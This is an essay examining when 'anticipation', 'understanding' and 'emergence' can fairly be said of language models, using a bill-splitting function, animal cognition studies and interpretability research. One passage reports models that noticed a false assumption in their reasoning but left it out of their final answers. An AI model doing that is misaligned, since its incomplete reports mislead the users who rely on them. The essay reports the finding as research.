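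Behaviour alone often can't show which kind of anticipation produced it. Butz and colleagues point out that a system might simulate the future when it makes a decision, or act on what it learned from earlier simulations. A language model could do the latter. During reinforcement learning, it might often write "what if nobody is at the table?" in its reasoning and earn a reward for the code that follows. Later it might write code to check for that case without first reasoning about it. The model would then have worked out the case during training, not in response to the current user.

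### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about when behavior counts as anticipation. Eurasian jays survive the winter mainly by eating food they stored in autumn, according to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. A young jay that stores food in its first autumn has never experienced a winter. Its ancestors survived because they stored food, and it inherited the tendency. The bird can therefore be well prepared for winter without representing it, so hoarding is poor evidence of foresight.

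An animal that provides for a need it doesn't currently have would be better evidence. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that only humans can override their current desires to satisfy possible future ones. A person who has just eaten can still pack a lunch for tomorrow. If the hypothesis is right, no other animal, when full, saves food because it is thinking about tomorrow's hunger.

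*Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes an experiment by Raby and colleagues on scrub-jays, a North American relative of the Eurasian jay. Eight birds first learned that one room always provided breakfast and another never did. During this period they received only powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they had no chance to learn that storing food in a particular room was useful. Then, on a single evening and without warning, they received whole items of food that they could store.

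The birds put an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. If they had no preference, a difference this large would turn up only about 2% of the time. They had eaten their fill, so they weren't responding to present hunger.

The main objection is that a bird might store more food where it has gone hungry, without representing the next morning. Raby and colleagues did a related experiment, described in *Episodic memory in animals?*, in which the two rooms offered different breakfasts. Jays in this kind of experiment tend to store each food where it will be missing. Hunger can't easily explain that, because both rooms provide a meal. But the birds would do the same if they simply tended to store a food where they hadn't found it before.

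Suddendorf and Corballis also objected to the claim that jays anticipate future desires. They argued, as *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports, that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable later. The wider evidence is mixed. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays did not prefer the room without breakfast. In tests of planning for a need other than the present one, squirrel monkeys succeeded while rats and rhesus macaques apparently failed. Some results in this field have not held up when researchers repeated the experiments.

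The scrub-jays had to learn which room lacked breakfast, so their choice of room was probably more than an inherited habit of hoarding. It is much less clear whether they represented the next morning.

### Habits that happen to suit the future

Training could prepare a language model for an empty table much as evolution prepares a jay for winter. The model's behaviour would then suit an empty table even if nothing inside the model represented one.

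The bill function contains a clearer example of such a fit. If the restaurant refunds a total of 1.00 to three people and someone enters it as −100 cents, the function returns −33, −33 and −34. This is correct, although the function has no code specifically for refunds, because Python rounds the result of this division down, even below zero. Java's ordinary whole-number division rounds towards zero, so the same design would produce four shares for three people. The correct refund doesn't show that the model anticipated refunds, because it may have chosen a common way to share out cents in Python and got the right result by luck.

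The jay experiment used powdered food to rule out habit as an explanation, since the birds couldn't be rewarded for the behaviour before the test. Researchers can't control a language model's past so closely, so they would need an invented case such as the counting gate.

### Testing the definitions on the bill

Each definition leads to a different test, and the answer may depend on whether the question is about the model's own later text, an input the code will receive, or something the user will need.

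Implicit anticipation requires only a good result. The function passes for later text because its first line counts in cents, which suits the last line, and it passes for an input of zero people because the code rejects it. To find out whether the function meets the user's needs, somebody has to ask the user. It will satisfy the friends at dinner, but not the restaurant that wants an empty list for zero people. Results on Foresight-SWE show that language models pass many such tests, but not reliably.

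To test for payoff anticipation, researchers would look for an internal estimate of how well each possible continuation would turn out. They would then lower the estimate for the version with the check and see whether the model left the check out. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that such an estimate exists, because it can make rewarded answers more likely without teaching the model to predict rewards. Silva and colleagues used probes to predict test results, but those probes can't show what information the models used.

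Sensory anticipation hardly applies to a model that writes five lines of code in one go, because it receives no new outside information while writing. It could apply to an agent that runs the code. Researchers could check whether the agent represents the output it expects, and whether changing that expectation changes how it responds to the real output.

State anticipation requires a representation of a later situation that changes what the model writes now. The "rabbit" experiment with Claude meets this standard for later text, as do some results on articles and short programs in open models. Nobody has tried such an experiment on `total_cents`. The model will write the planned word itself, so "rabbit" works more like a goal than a forecast. Butz and colleagues include goals in their account of anticipation because a representation of the desired result comes before the action. But the model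 doesn't decide whether anyone will sit at the table, so success with rhymes doesn't show that it can predict a program's inputs.

To test whether the model considered later inputs, researchers could use the experiments already suggested for the check, suppressing an internal representation of an empty table or deleting that case from the model's written reasoning. They could test whether it considered the user's needs in the same way, by deleting a sentence such as "the restaurant's accounts have to balance" and seeing whether the model handles the spare cent differently. The sentence would have to come from the model's own reasoning, because if the user had supplied it, the model would only be following instructions.

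Rosen's short definition is close to state anticipation, but a predictive model should cover more than one situation. Researchers would want to show that the same internal mechanism predicts what the division does with zero people, one person and a refund, and that the language model uses these predictions as it writes.

In the table, "untested" means that published experiments have not established whether a prediction of the right kind affects what the model does.

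| Definition | Later text | Later inputs | The user's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit anticipation | Met | Met in some cases | Met in some cases |
| Payoff anticipation | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Sensory anticipation | Does not apply | Untested, and only for agents | Untested, and only for agents |
| State anticipation | Met in some models, mostly for rhymes and articles | Untested | Untested |
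| Rosen's predictive model | Partly met, by the same results | Untested | Untested |
| Soto-Astorga and Letelier's four conditions | Not met | Not met | Not met |

People who say that a model anticipated an edge case are usually referring to later inputs, and the evidence supports only implicit anticipation of those.

### Experience and concern

Some people would reject the whole table because they think only a conscious being can anticipate anything. In everyday English, someone who anticipates a holiday may be looking forward to it, and there is no good evidence that a language model looks forward to anything.

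But people also anticipate a lot without being aware of it. Riegler, in *Whose Anticipations?*, gives the example of expert tennis players, who judge from their opponent's posture where the ball will go before it has been hit. Conscious responses would be too slow. The players have learned what human bodies can and can't do, and Riegler suggests that a professional would look inept against a Martian whose body worked differently. The professional would be in much the same position as the plants in New York.

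Riegler also relies on experiments by Benjamin Libet, who asked people to bend a finger or an arm whenever they liked and to note the position of a rotating dot at the moment they decided. Brain activity leading up to the movement began about 550 milliseconds before it, but people reported deciding only about 200 milliseconds before it. Critics dispute much of what Libet concluded about free will, but Riegler needs only the more modest claim that a voluntary action begins unconsciously.

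These examples show that a particular act of anticipation need not be conscious, but the tennis players are conscious beings who want to win, so the examples don't show that something with no experience at all could anticipate. Rosen's definition and that of Butz and colleagues leave experience out. A writer can therefore use the word in their sense for a language model without settling whether the model has experience, provided that readers know which sense is meant.

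The word "anticipate" suggests concern more strongly when it is applied to a person's needs. A waiter who anticipates what a guest will want seems to care whether the guest gets it. But someone can predict a need without caring about the person, just as a burglar can correctly anticipate that a family will be away in August. Even the burglar wants something, though, and *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that standards of success and failure must come from an organism's stake in its own continued existence. None of the tests on the bill function could show that a language model has such a stake or cares about the restaurant, so it is safer to say that its answer covers something the user is likely to need.

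### Looser uses and better wordings

Objecting to the word "anticipate" can seem pedantic. People say that a tax form anticipates taxpayers with two jobs without implying that the form was thinking, and they might mean "the model anticipated the empty table" in the same way.

Unlike with tax forms, people disagree about what language models can do, so a listener who hears that a model "anticipated" a problem can't tell whether the speaker means that the code works or that the model predicted the problem. Butz and colleagues think loose everyday usage has caused misunderstandings about anticipation in their field.

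The two meanings of "anticipates" also lead to different expectations. A model that only has a habit of checking divisors will probably miss less familiar problems, while one that predicts what the code will do should catch some of them. A user deciding what else to test needs to know which kind of model they are more likely to have. Someone who takes the intentional stance may still find "anticipates" useful for predicting what a model will do, but should drop the word when those predictions fail.

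It is easy to be more exact than "anticipation". A user who runs the function with zero people can say that the function "handles a case the request did not mention". Someone who has tried many similar requests might say that the model "usually checks for zero before it divides". If editing the model's reasoning changed the code, one could fairly say that the model "raised the possibility of an empty table, and the code depended on it".

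A speaker can say that a model "anticipated" something without further explanation when they name the thing and an experiment has shown that a representation of it, before it came up, changed what the model wrote. By this standard, Claude anticipated the word "rabbit", but nobody has yet shown that a model anticipated an empty table.

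## When the word "understanding" is warranted

People who say that a model anticipated the empty table often add that it understood the task. The check alone is weak evidence of understanding, since habit could have produced it. The evidence needed depends on what understanding requires. Some require a link between words and the world, others the ability to use a concept correctly in varied cases, and others a particular kind of organisation inside the model.

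### Words and the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Such intentions are about something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it, and they argue that a system trained only on words cannot learn to do this.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never encountered the things they discuss, but it learns to predict B's replies well. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that, and A takes it as an opinion. Later, a bear attacks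 A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants can give sensible advice about bears. This weakens one part of the argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument covers only systems trained on text alone, and developers now also use images, human ratings and the results of running code. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that the octopus's shallow understanding is supposed to show once the questions get harder. If it might never show, the argument has to depend on the definition of meaning. Mollo and Millière discuss a version of that kind in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), where the people on the islands might never notice the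 switch.

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is very strict. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that a translation program could have a rich internal model of the world and use it to interpret every sentence, yet still work without meaning by this definition if it had built that model from language alone. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a less strict definition, based on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense because they present it differently. A model trained on text may lack reference and still capture something of sense.

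Others accept the definition but doubt that text leaves the octopus so helpless. Researchers can line up a text model's internal map of words with an image model's map of pictures using a simple mathematical transformation, even though the two models learned separately. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the octopus could use a similar match to find out what the islanders' words refer to. That seems possible, but the octopus would need a second map to match the first, and a model trained only on text doesn't have one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concludes more modestly that the octopus lacks some crucial information, and that whether a given model lacks it too depends on its training data.

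Bender and Koller also give a programming version, which is closer to the bill function. A model reads all the Java code on GitHub without running any, then has to work out what a program will output. They think it couldn't learn this, because the code alone doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes tests, which state the expected output for each input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for programs that run correctly. So even by this strict standard, a model could learn what dividing by zero does in Python.

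Understanding the user's request is harder, because the model has to work out what this user intended. If it had no way to tell whether it was writing for the friends at dinner or for the restaurant that wants an empty list, it got the intention right only by luck.

### Using the same concept elsewhere

A more practical standard is what else the model can do with the concept, regardless of how it learned its words. Someone who understands division can handle new cases and say what would happen if the numbers were different.

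A model that understands division should also check for an empty list before computing an average, and it should leave out the check when zero is harmless. A bill of zero split among three people gives each a share of zero, and code that divides by a fixed number such as four needs no check. A model with only a habit of guarding against zero would add needless checks in both cases.

Understanding money involves more than splitting amounts into whole cents. The yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, so a program that converts every amount to hundredths before dividing it could leave people in Japan owing fractions of a yen, which they can't pay.

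Fairness is harder still. The bill function always charges the spare cents to the people at the start of the list. This hardly matters at one dinner, but suppose a company uses the function to split a million invoices among the same three departments, always in the same order. About a third of the invoices will leave one cent over and another third two, so the first department will pay roughly 6,667 dollars more than the third. A model that understood why people split bills equally might rotate the order, or at least mention the problem. It might also mention that the equal split the user asked for could be unfair to a friend who only had a coffee.

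The original answer shows only that the model can write one guard against zero and one correct way to share out cents.

### Grades of understanding inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look at the mechanisms behind a model's answers. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three grades of it by what the model connects.

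Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and for text about it in several languages, including descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. The feature also affected what Claude wrote. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

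For the bill function, suppressing a model's representation of an empty table could test for such a concept, if the same feature was also active for an empty guest list and the phrase "nobody turned up".

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks them as they change. The evidence comes from the small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where a single move can flip many discs. Researchers trained it without any of the games that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and it still produced legal moves in those games. When they altered its internal record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The record mattered less late in a game, perhaps because simpler rules were then enough.

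A model would need this kind of tracking to handle the table of three children who eat free, where the number of payers falls to zero even though no one leaves.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's example is addition on a loop, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers trained a small transformer to do this on a loop of 113 numbers. At first it memorised the sums it was given and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps around a circle and then 71 more, which takes it past the full circle of 113 to 13. It does this on five circles, with a different step size on each, and combines the results to pick out the right number.

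The spare cents in the bill function are a remainder of the same kind, so next-token training can evidently teach a network a rule for remainders. The network learned the rule only when training also penalised large internal numbers, which pushed it towards a compact solution, and it could do nothing else. A pocket calculator also applies a compact rule for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network discovered its rule, whereas engineers built the calculator's. That difference is real, but someone who expects understanding to include knowing when to add will still say that both lack it.

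Large models mix good mechanisms with poor ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at about 92 and others that work out the last digit, and together they give 95. For logical arguments, researchers have found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's form, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with an absurd premise, such as that all vegetations are institutions.

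The check for zero people could come from a mixture like this. The model might have both a habit of guarding divisions and a mechanism that represents what happens when nobody pays, and both might make the `if` line more likely. It would then be wrong to attribute the line to habit alone or to understanding alone. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show which mechanisms a model relies on. Cases where the habit and the rule give different answers are more informative, and many sceptics base their arguments on failures in such cases.

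### Defining a concept but failing to use it

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

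The model has been compared to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on tests set by other teachers. The tutor may suspect that the student memorised the questions. One such failure should make us less confident that the model understands, but it doesn't prove that the capacity is missing.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstood the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model that passes the keystone but then fails to use the concept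 has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

They used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, write an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. Even when a model had defined the concept correctly, it misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

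The researchers also had models write examples and later judge whether those examples fitted the concept. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the three tasks, and its last column shows how often a model contradicted itself.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
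| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, hardly ever contradicted itself but did worst at editing. A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency is not enough for understanding.

The figures for classifying and for self-contradiction are half those in the paper, which doubled them so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The objection has merit, but the post also halves the scores for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

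The post's more serious objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its later performance improved only modestly. But they didn't give the tasks to people, and only report that some of the models' mistakes are ones that nobody who understood the concept would make. The post's author doubts that people would do as badly as the models, which seems right, but the study doesn't show how large the difference is.

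All seven models are now old, but similar gaps have appeared since. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can use what they recognise about a character's state of mind. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that the shopper will put it back. On one set of questions, a Llama model recognised the state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. On another set, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 percentage points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

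In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), two small OpenAI models answered questions about competing sellers who choose where to set up shop. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in about a quarter of 135 cases but acted on it in only one. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under one set of instructions it stated the right principle as often as it acted correctly. The paper describes these equal rates as closing the gap, but its table suggests that in 14.8% of cases the model still stated the principle correctly and then acted wrongly.

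### Other explanations for failure

Sometimes the test is at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers to well-known physics benchmarks and found that some of the evaluations were broken. Of the 462 questions they validated or repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 417 acceptably in at least two of four attempts.

A sound test can also mislead, because a model may have a competence that its performance doesn't show. Grzankowski and colleagues take this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A tired person makes grammatical mistakes without losing their knowledge of grammar, and a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have trouble reading the letters rather than counting them. Something similar may explain the models' low scores on *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops in a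 picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. A model that can't follow a line through a picture may still understand what a loop is.

A model can also recognize a problem without mentioning it in its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models requests for recommendations that contained a false assumption. When a model detected the problem in its written reasoning, its final answer failed to mention it 26.9% of the time. In those cases, anyone who read only the answer would have concluded that the model had missed the problem.

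People make comparable mistakes. Those who answer when asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark usually know that it was Noah. People who study the words "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember "sleep" being on the list when it wasn't. Psychologists attribute such mistakes to quick associations that preempt what people know or remember, not to ignorance of the Bible or a lack of memory. Grzankowski and colleagues think the same may be true of models that give the stock answer to an altered riddle. This is a good reason not to infer too much from one kind of mistake, but it is a weaker reason when a model makes such mistakes across many subjects.

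It is also hard to say how closely a capacity has to match the human one. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Whether a model without that discomfort can have beliefs depends on whether the discomfort is part of what a belief is or merely accompanies belief in humans. Understanding raises the same problem. A person who understands division can usually explain it, use it and notice when someone else gets it wrong, but these abilities might occur together in people only because of how people learn. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a model can have some of these abilities without the others. A correct definition is therefore poor evidence that a model can use a concept, but their finding doesn't settle which of the abilities understanding requires.

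### Failures that still count

A failure is the strongest evidence against understanding when the test is sound, the model can read everything it needs, and the mistake persists after a reminder and time to think. The mistake should also be one that people who understand the concept rarely make.

GPT-4o's failed verse is weak evidence against understanding, because rhyming depends on sounds that the text doesn't spell out, and the model recognised afterwards that the lines didn't rhyme. Its mistakes in game theory are stronger evidence. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do, so a model that can state this definition has the information it needs to check an example. Llama's mistakes about characters' behaviour are similar, since the model was given the story. Training and prompting partly improved its performance, but this doesn't show that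 the model had the competence all along, because the extra help may have supplied it. The altered logic puzzles are stronger evidence than either set of mistakes, because people who attempted them did significantly better than the models.

In the bill example, forgetting the check once would be weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. The models that Patel and colleagues tested could repair about nine in ten of the defects once someone described them, so they usually understood the problem well enough to solve it. The evidence would be much stronger if a model explained that this restaurant treats an empty table as normal and then repeatedly wrote code that rejects one.

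It would be reasonable to say that a model understands when division fails if it added checks only where a divisor could be zero, also got the averages and the free meals right, and changed its code when the restaurant's rule changed. The model might still not understand why the first department would complain about paying 6,667 dollars more than the third.

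## When the word "emergence" is warranted

Nobody wrote a rule telling the model to check for an empty table, so people sometimes call the check emergent. The word has at least four meanings, and each needs different evidence.

### Four meanings

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the most common definition of emergence in research on language models. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A standard example is adding three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

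Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whatever the model's size. They have applied the word to legal reasoning and reasoning by analogy, for instance. Many people use it just to mean that a model did something that surprised them.

Complexity science, which studies systems with many interacting parts, uses "emergence" in a more technical sense. It means that the parts are organised so that a much shorter description of the system can still predict what it will do. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from properties such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules.

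Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and how they interact, although it may be very hard to predict. A strongly emergent property could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. The bill function gives no reason to suspect it, because anyone who had the model's weights, the request and a record of the random picks could recalculate every token.

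Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that language models' abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics and biology. An ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network rather than any one neuron, and nobody can in practice predict it from the neurons. This supports weak emergence at most, since Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Belonging to the whole is also too easy a test, because few people would call the bill function emergent even though no single line of it splits a bill.

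### How a score can create a jump

Suppose the check for zero people takes ten tokens, and any wrong token breaks it. For example, writing `people < 0` instead of `people < 1` would make the check accept zero people. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
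|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the pass rate rises from about 11% to about 60%. A researcher who tested only a few model sizes and recorded only passes and failures could easily mistake this steady improvement for a sudden new ability.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many claims of emergence arose this way. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had called emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scores. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, performance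 improved smoothly with model size.

Small tests can also make a weak ability look like no ability, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will probably score zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did arithmetic better than chance. They also deliberately made image-recognition networks that improved gradually seem to acquire an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

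The calculation is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because mistakes are not independent. A model that has written `if people <` has probably started the check properly and will probably finish it, so its pass rate would be higher than in the table. Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic well. A model that answers 2,724 when asked for 4,237 + 5,487 has only the first digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 too low.

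The restaurant has a similar reason to prefer pass-or-fail scoring. Its software either copes with an empty table or doesn't, and a check with nine correct tokens out of ten may be useless. The jump in usefulness is real even if nothing changed suddenly inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that the scoring produced some of the claimed cases of emergence, and they don't rule out that some abilities do appear suddenly.

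### Jumps that remain

Several later studies used continuous measures, which give credit for partial improvement, and still found something like a threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same kind of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error in pretraining fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The probability they gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, showed the same threshold.

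The scores climbed gradually after this threshold, without much of a leap. A second continuous measure, which compares all the model's probabilities with the right answer, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that such a measure can improve without the model getting better at the task, because the model may only have become less confident in its wrong answers.

Du and colleagues also found that models with the same prediction error did about equally well regardless of size. Size matters partly because larger models usually predict better, but a small model with better training can match a larger one. The researchers note that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. An ability that is "absent in small models" now may therefore appear in later small models with better training.

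A failure in one generation of models is similarly weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3's developers suspected the cause was its design or its training on next-token prediction. PaLM, a later model with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, did better than chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

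*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values, among other things. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

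At many sizes, models trained with different random seeds fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trained one model of each size might get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a sudden jump. With other seeds, the same sizes could produce a smooth curve.

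In a related experiment with real language models, Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, some of the 80 versions scored near 0% on MMLU and the rest scored 25% or more, though guessing alone would give 25%. The versions differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with a letter in the required format, so that ability was most of what emerged.

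*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It compares ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

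The probability of the correct token also rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, so pass-or-fail scoring can't have caused the jump. The copies were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so a rise that looks instant might have taken hundreds of steps.

Baherwani and colleagues also explained what had changed. A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on. At the jump, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy. When the researchers transferred the new attention patterns of a few heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could largely do the task too. The tasks are simple and the models tiny by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities the same way.

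A model's size can also strictly limit what it can do. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. Having enough layers makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it, as Zhao and colleagues' failed runs illustrate.

By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. This is compatible with the earlier results, because if individual models acquire an ability suddenly but at different sizes and times, the average over thousands of them will still change gradually. The growth of latent planning with model size is harder to classify, because Hanna and Ameisen tested only five sizes, too few to distinguish a jump from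 a steady rise.

### A shorter description that still predicts

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think a claim of emergence needs evidence that a network has reorganised itself, so that a few higher-level variables can predict its behaviour without reference to millions of weights. They think the argument over jumps misses the point. The flow of water is emergent in their sense, though it involves no sudden change. A half-written program may do nothing until its last loop is in place and then work perfectly, but this sudden success isn't emergence.

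They list five conditions and say "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. The right-hand column of the table gives a possible example of each in a model that writes code.

| Condition | What it requires | Possible evidence in a coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Larger models have one representation of "this number may be zero" where smaller ones have many separate habits |
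| Criticality | The new organisation appears rapidly, as when water freezes | The habits give way to that representation within a short stretch of training |
| Compression | The system forms a compact internal representation and uses it | The model uses the same representation for bills, averages and free meals |
| Novel bases | The system discovers an internal "alphabet" for describing regularities | A few features, such as "count" and "may be empty", combine to cover many programs |
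| Generalisation | What the system learned from one task helps with others | What it learned from division also helps it find the largest item in a list that may be empty |

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, produces electricity under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in complexity from its surroundings, as brains and economies do. Language models are in this second group because they learn from vast amounts of text.

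Knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties, and the paper gives the flocking of birds as an example. But emergence is harder to establish in these systems, because training may have put the behaviour there. The more information about the world text contains, the less remarkable it is that a model trained on text has that information too. This is a serious problem for calling the check in the bill function emergent, because programmers have published the same precaution so many times.

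However, training a network on a behaviour doesn't specify how the network produces it. The small network that added on a loop of 113 numbers was trained to add, but it developed its method of treating numbers as angles without being trained to use it. This seems a good example of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, and the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are another candidate.

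Krakauer and colleagues are more doubtful about the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. They say there is only weak evidence that the network uses its internal model of the board. That seems too harsh, because altering this model changed the network's moves. Their other doubt is more persuasive. A later study suggested that the supposed board model was a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. If so, the board is a convenient description, but the network hasn't found a compact method of its own.

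A coding model could turn out the same way. Researchers might find that it represents possible zeros in bills, averages and empty lists, but uses a separate rule for each. The model would pass many tests of generalisation without meeting the condition on compression. Krakauer and colleagues don't specify how many conditions are enough, so people who accept their account could still disagree about the model.

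### Capability and intelligence

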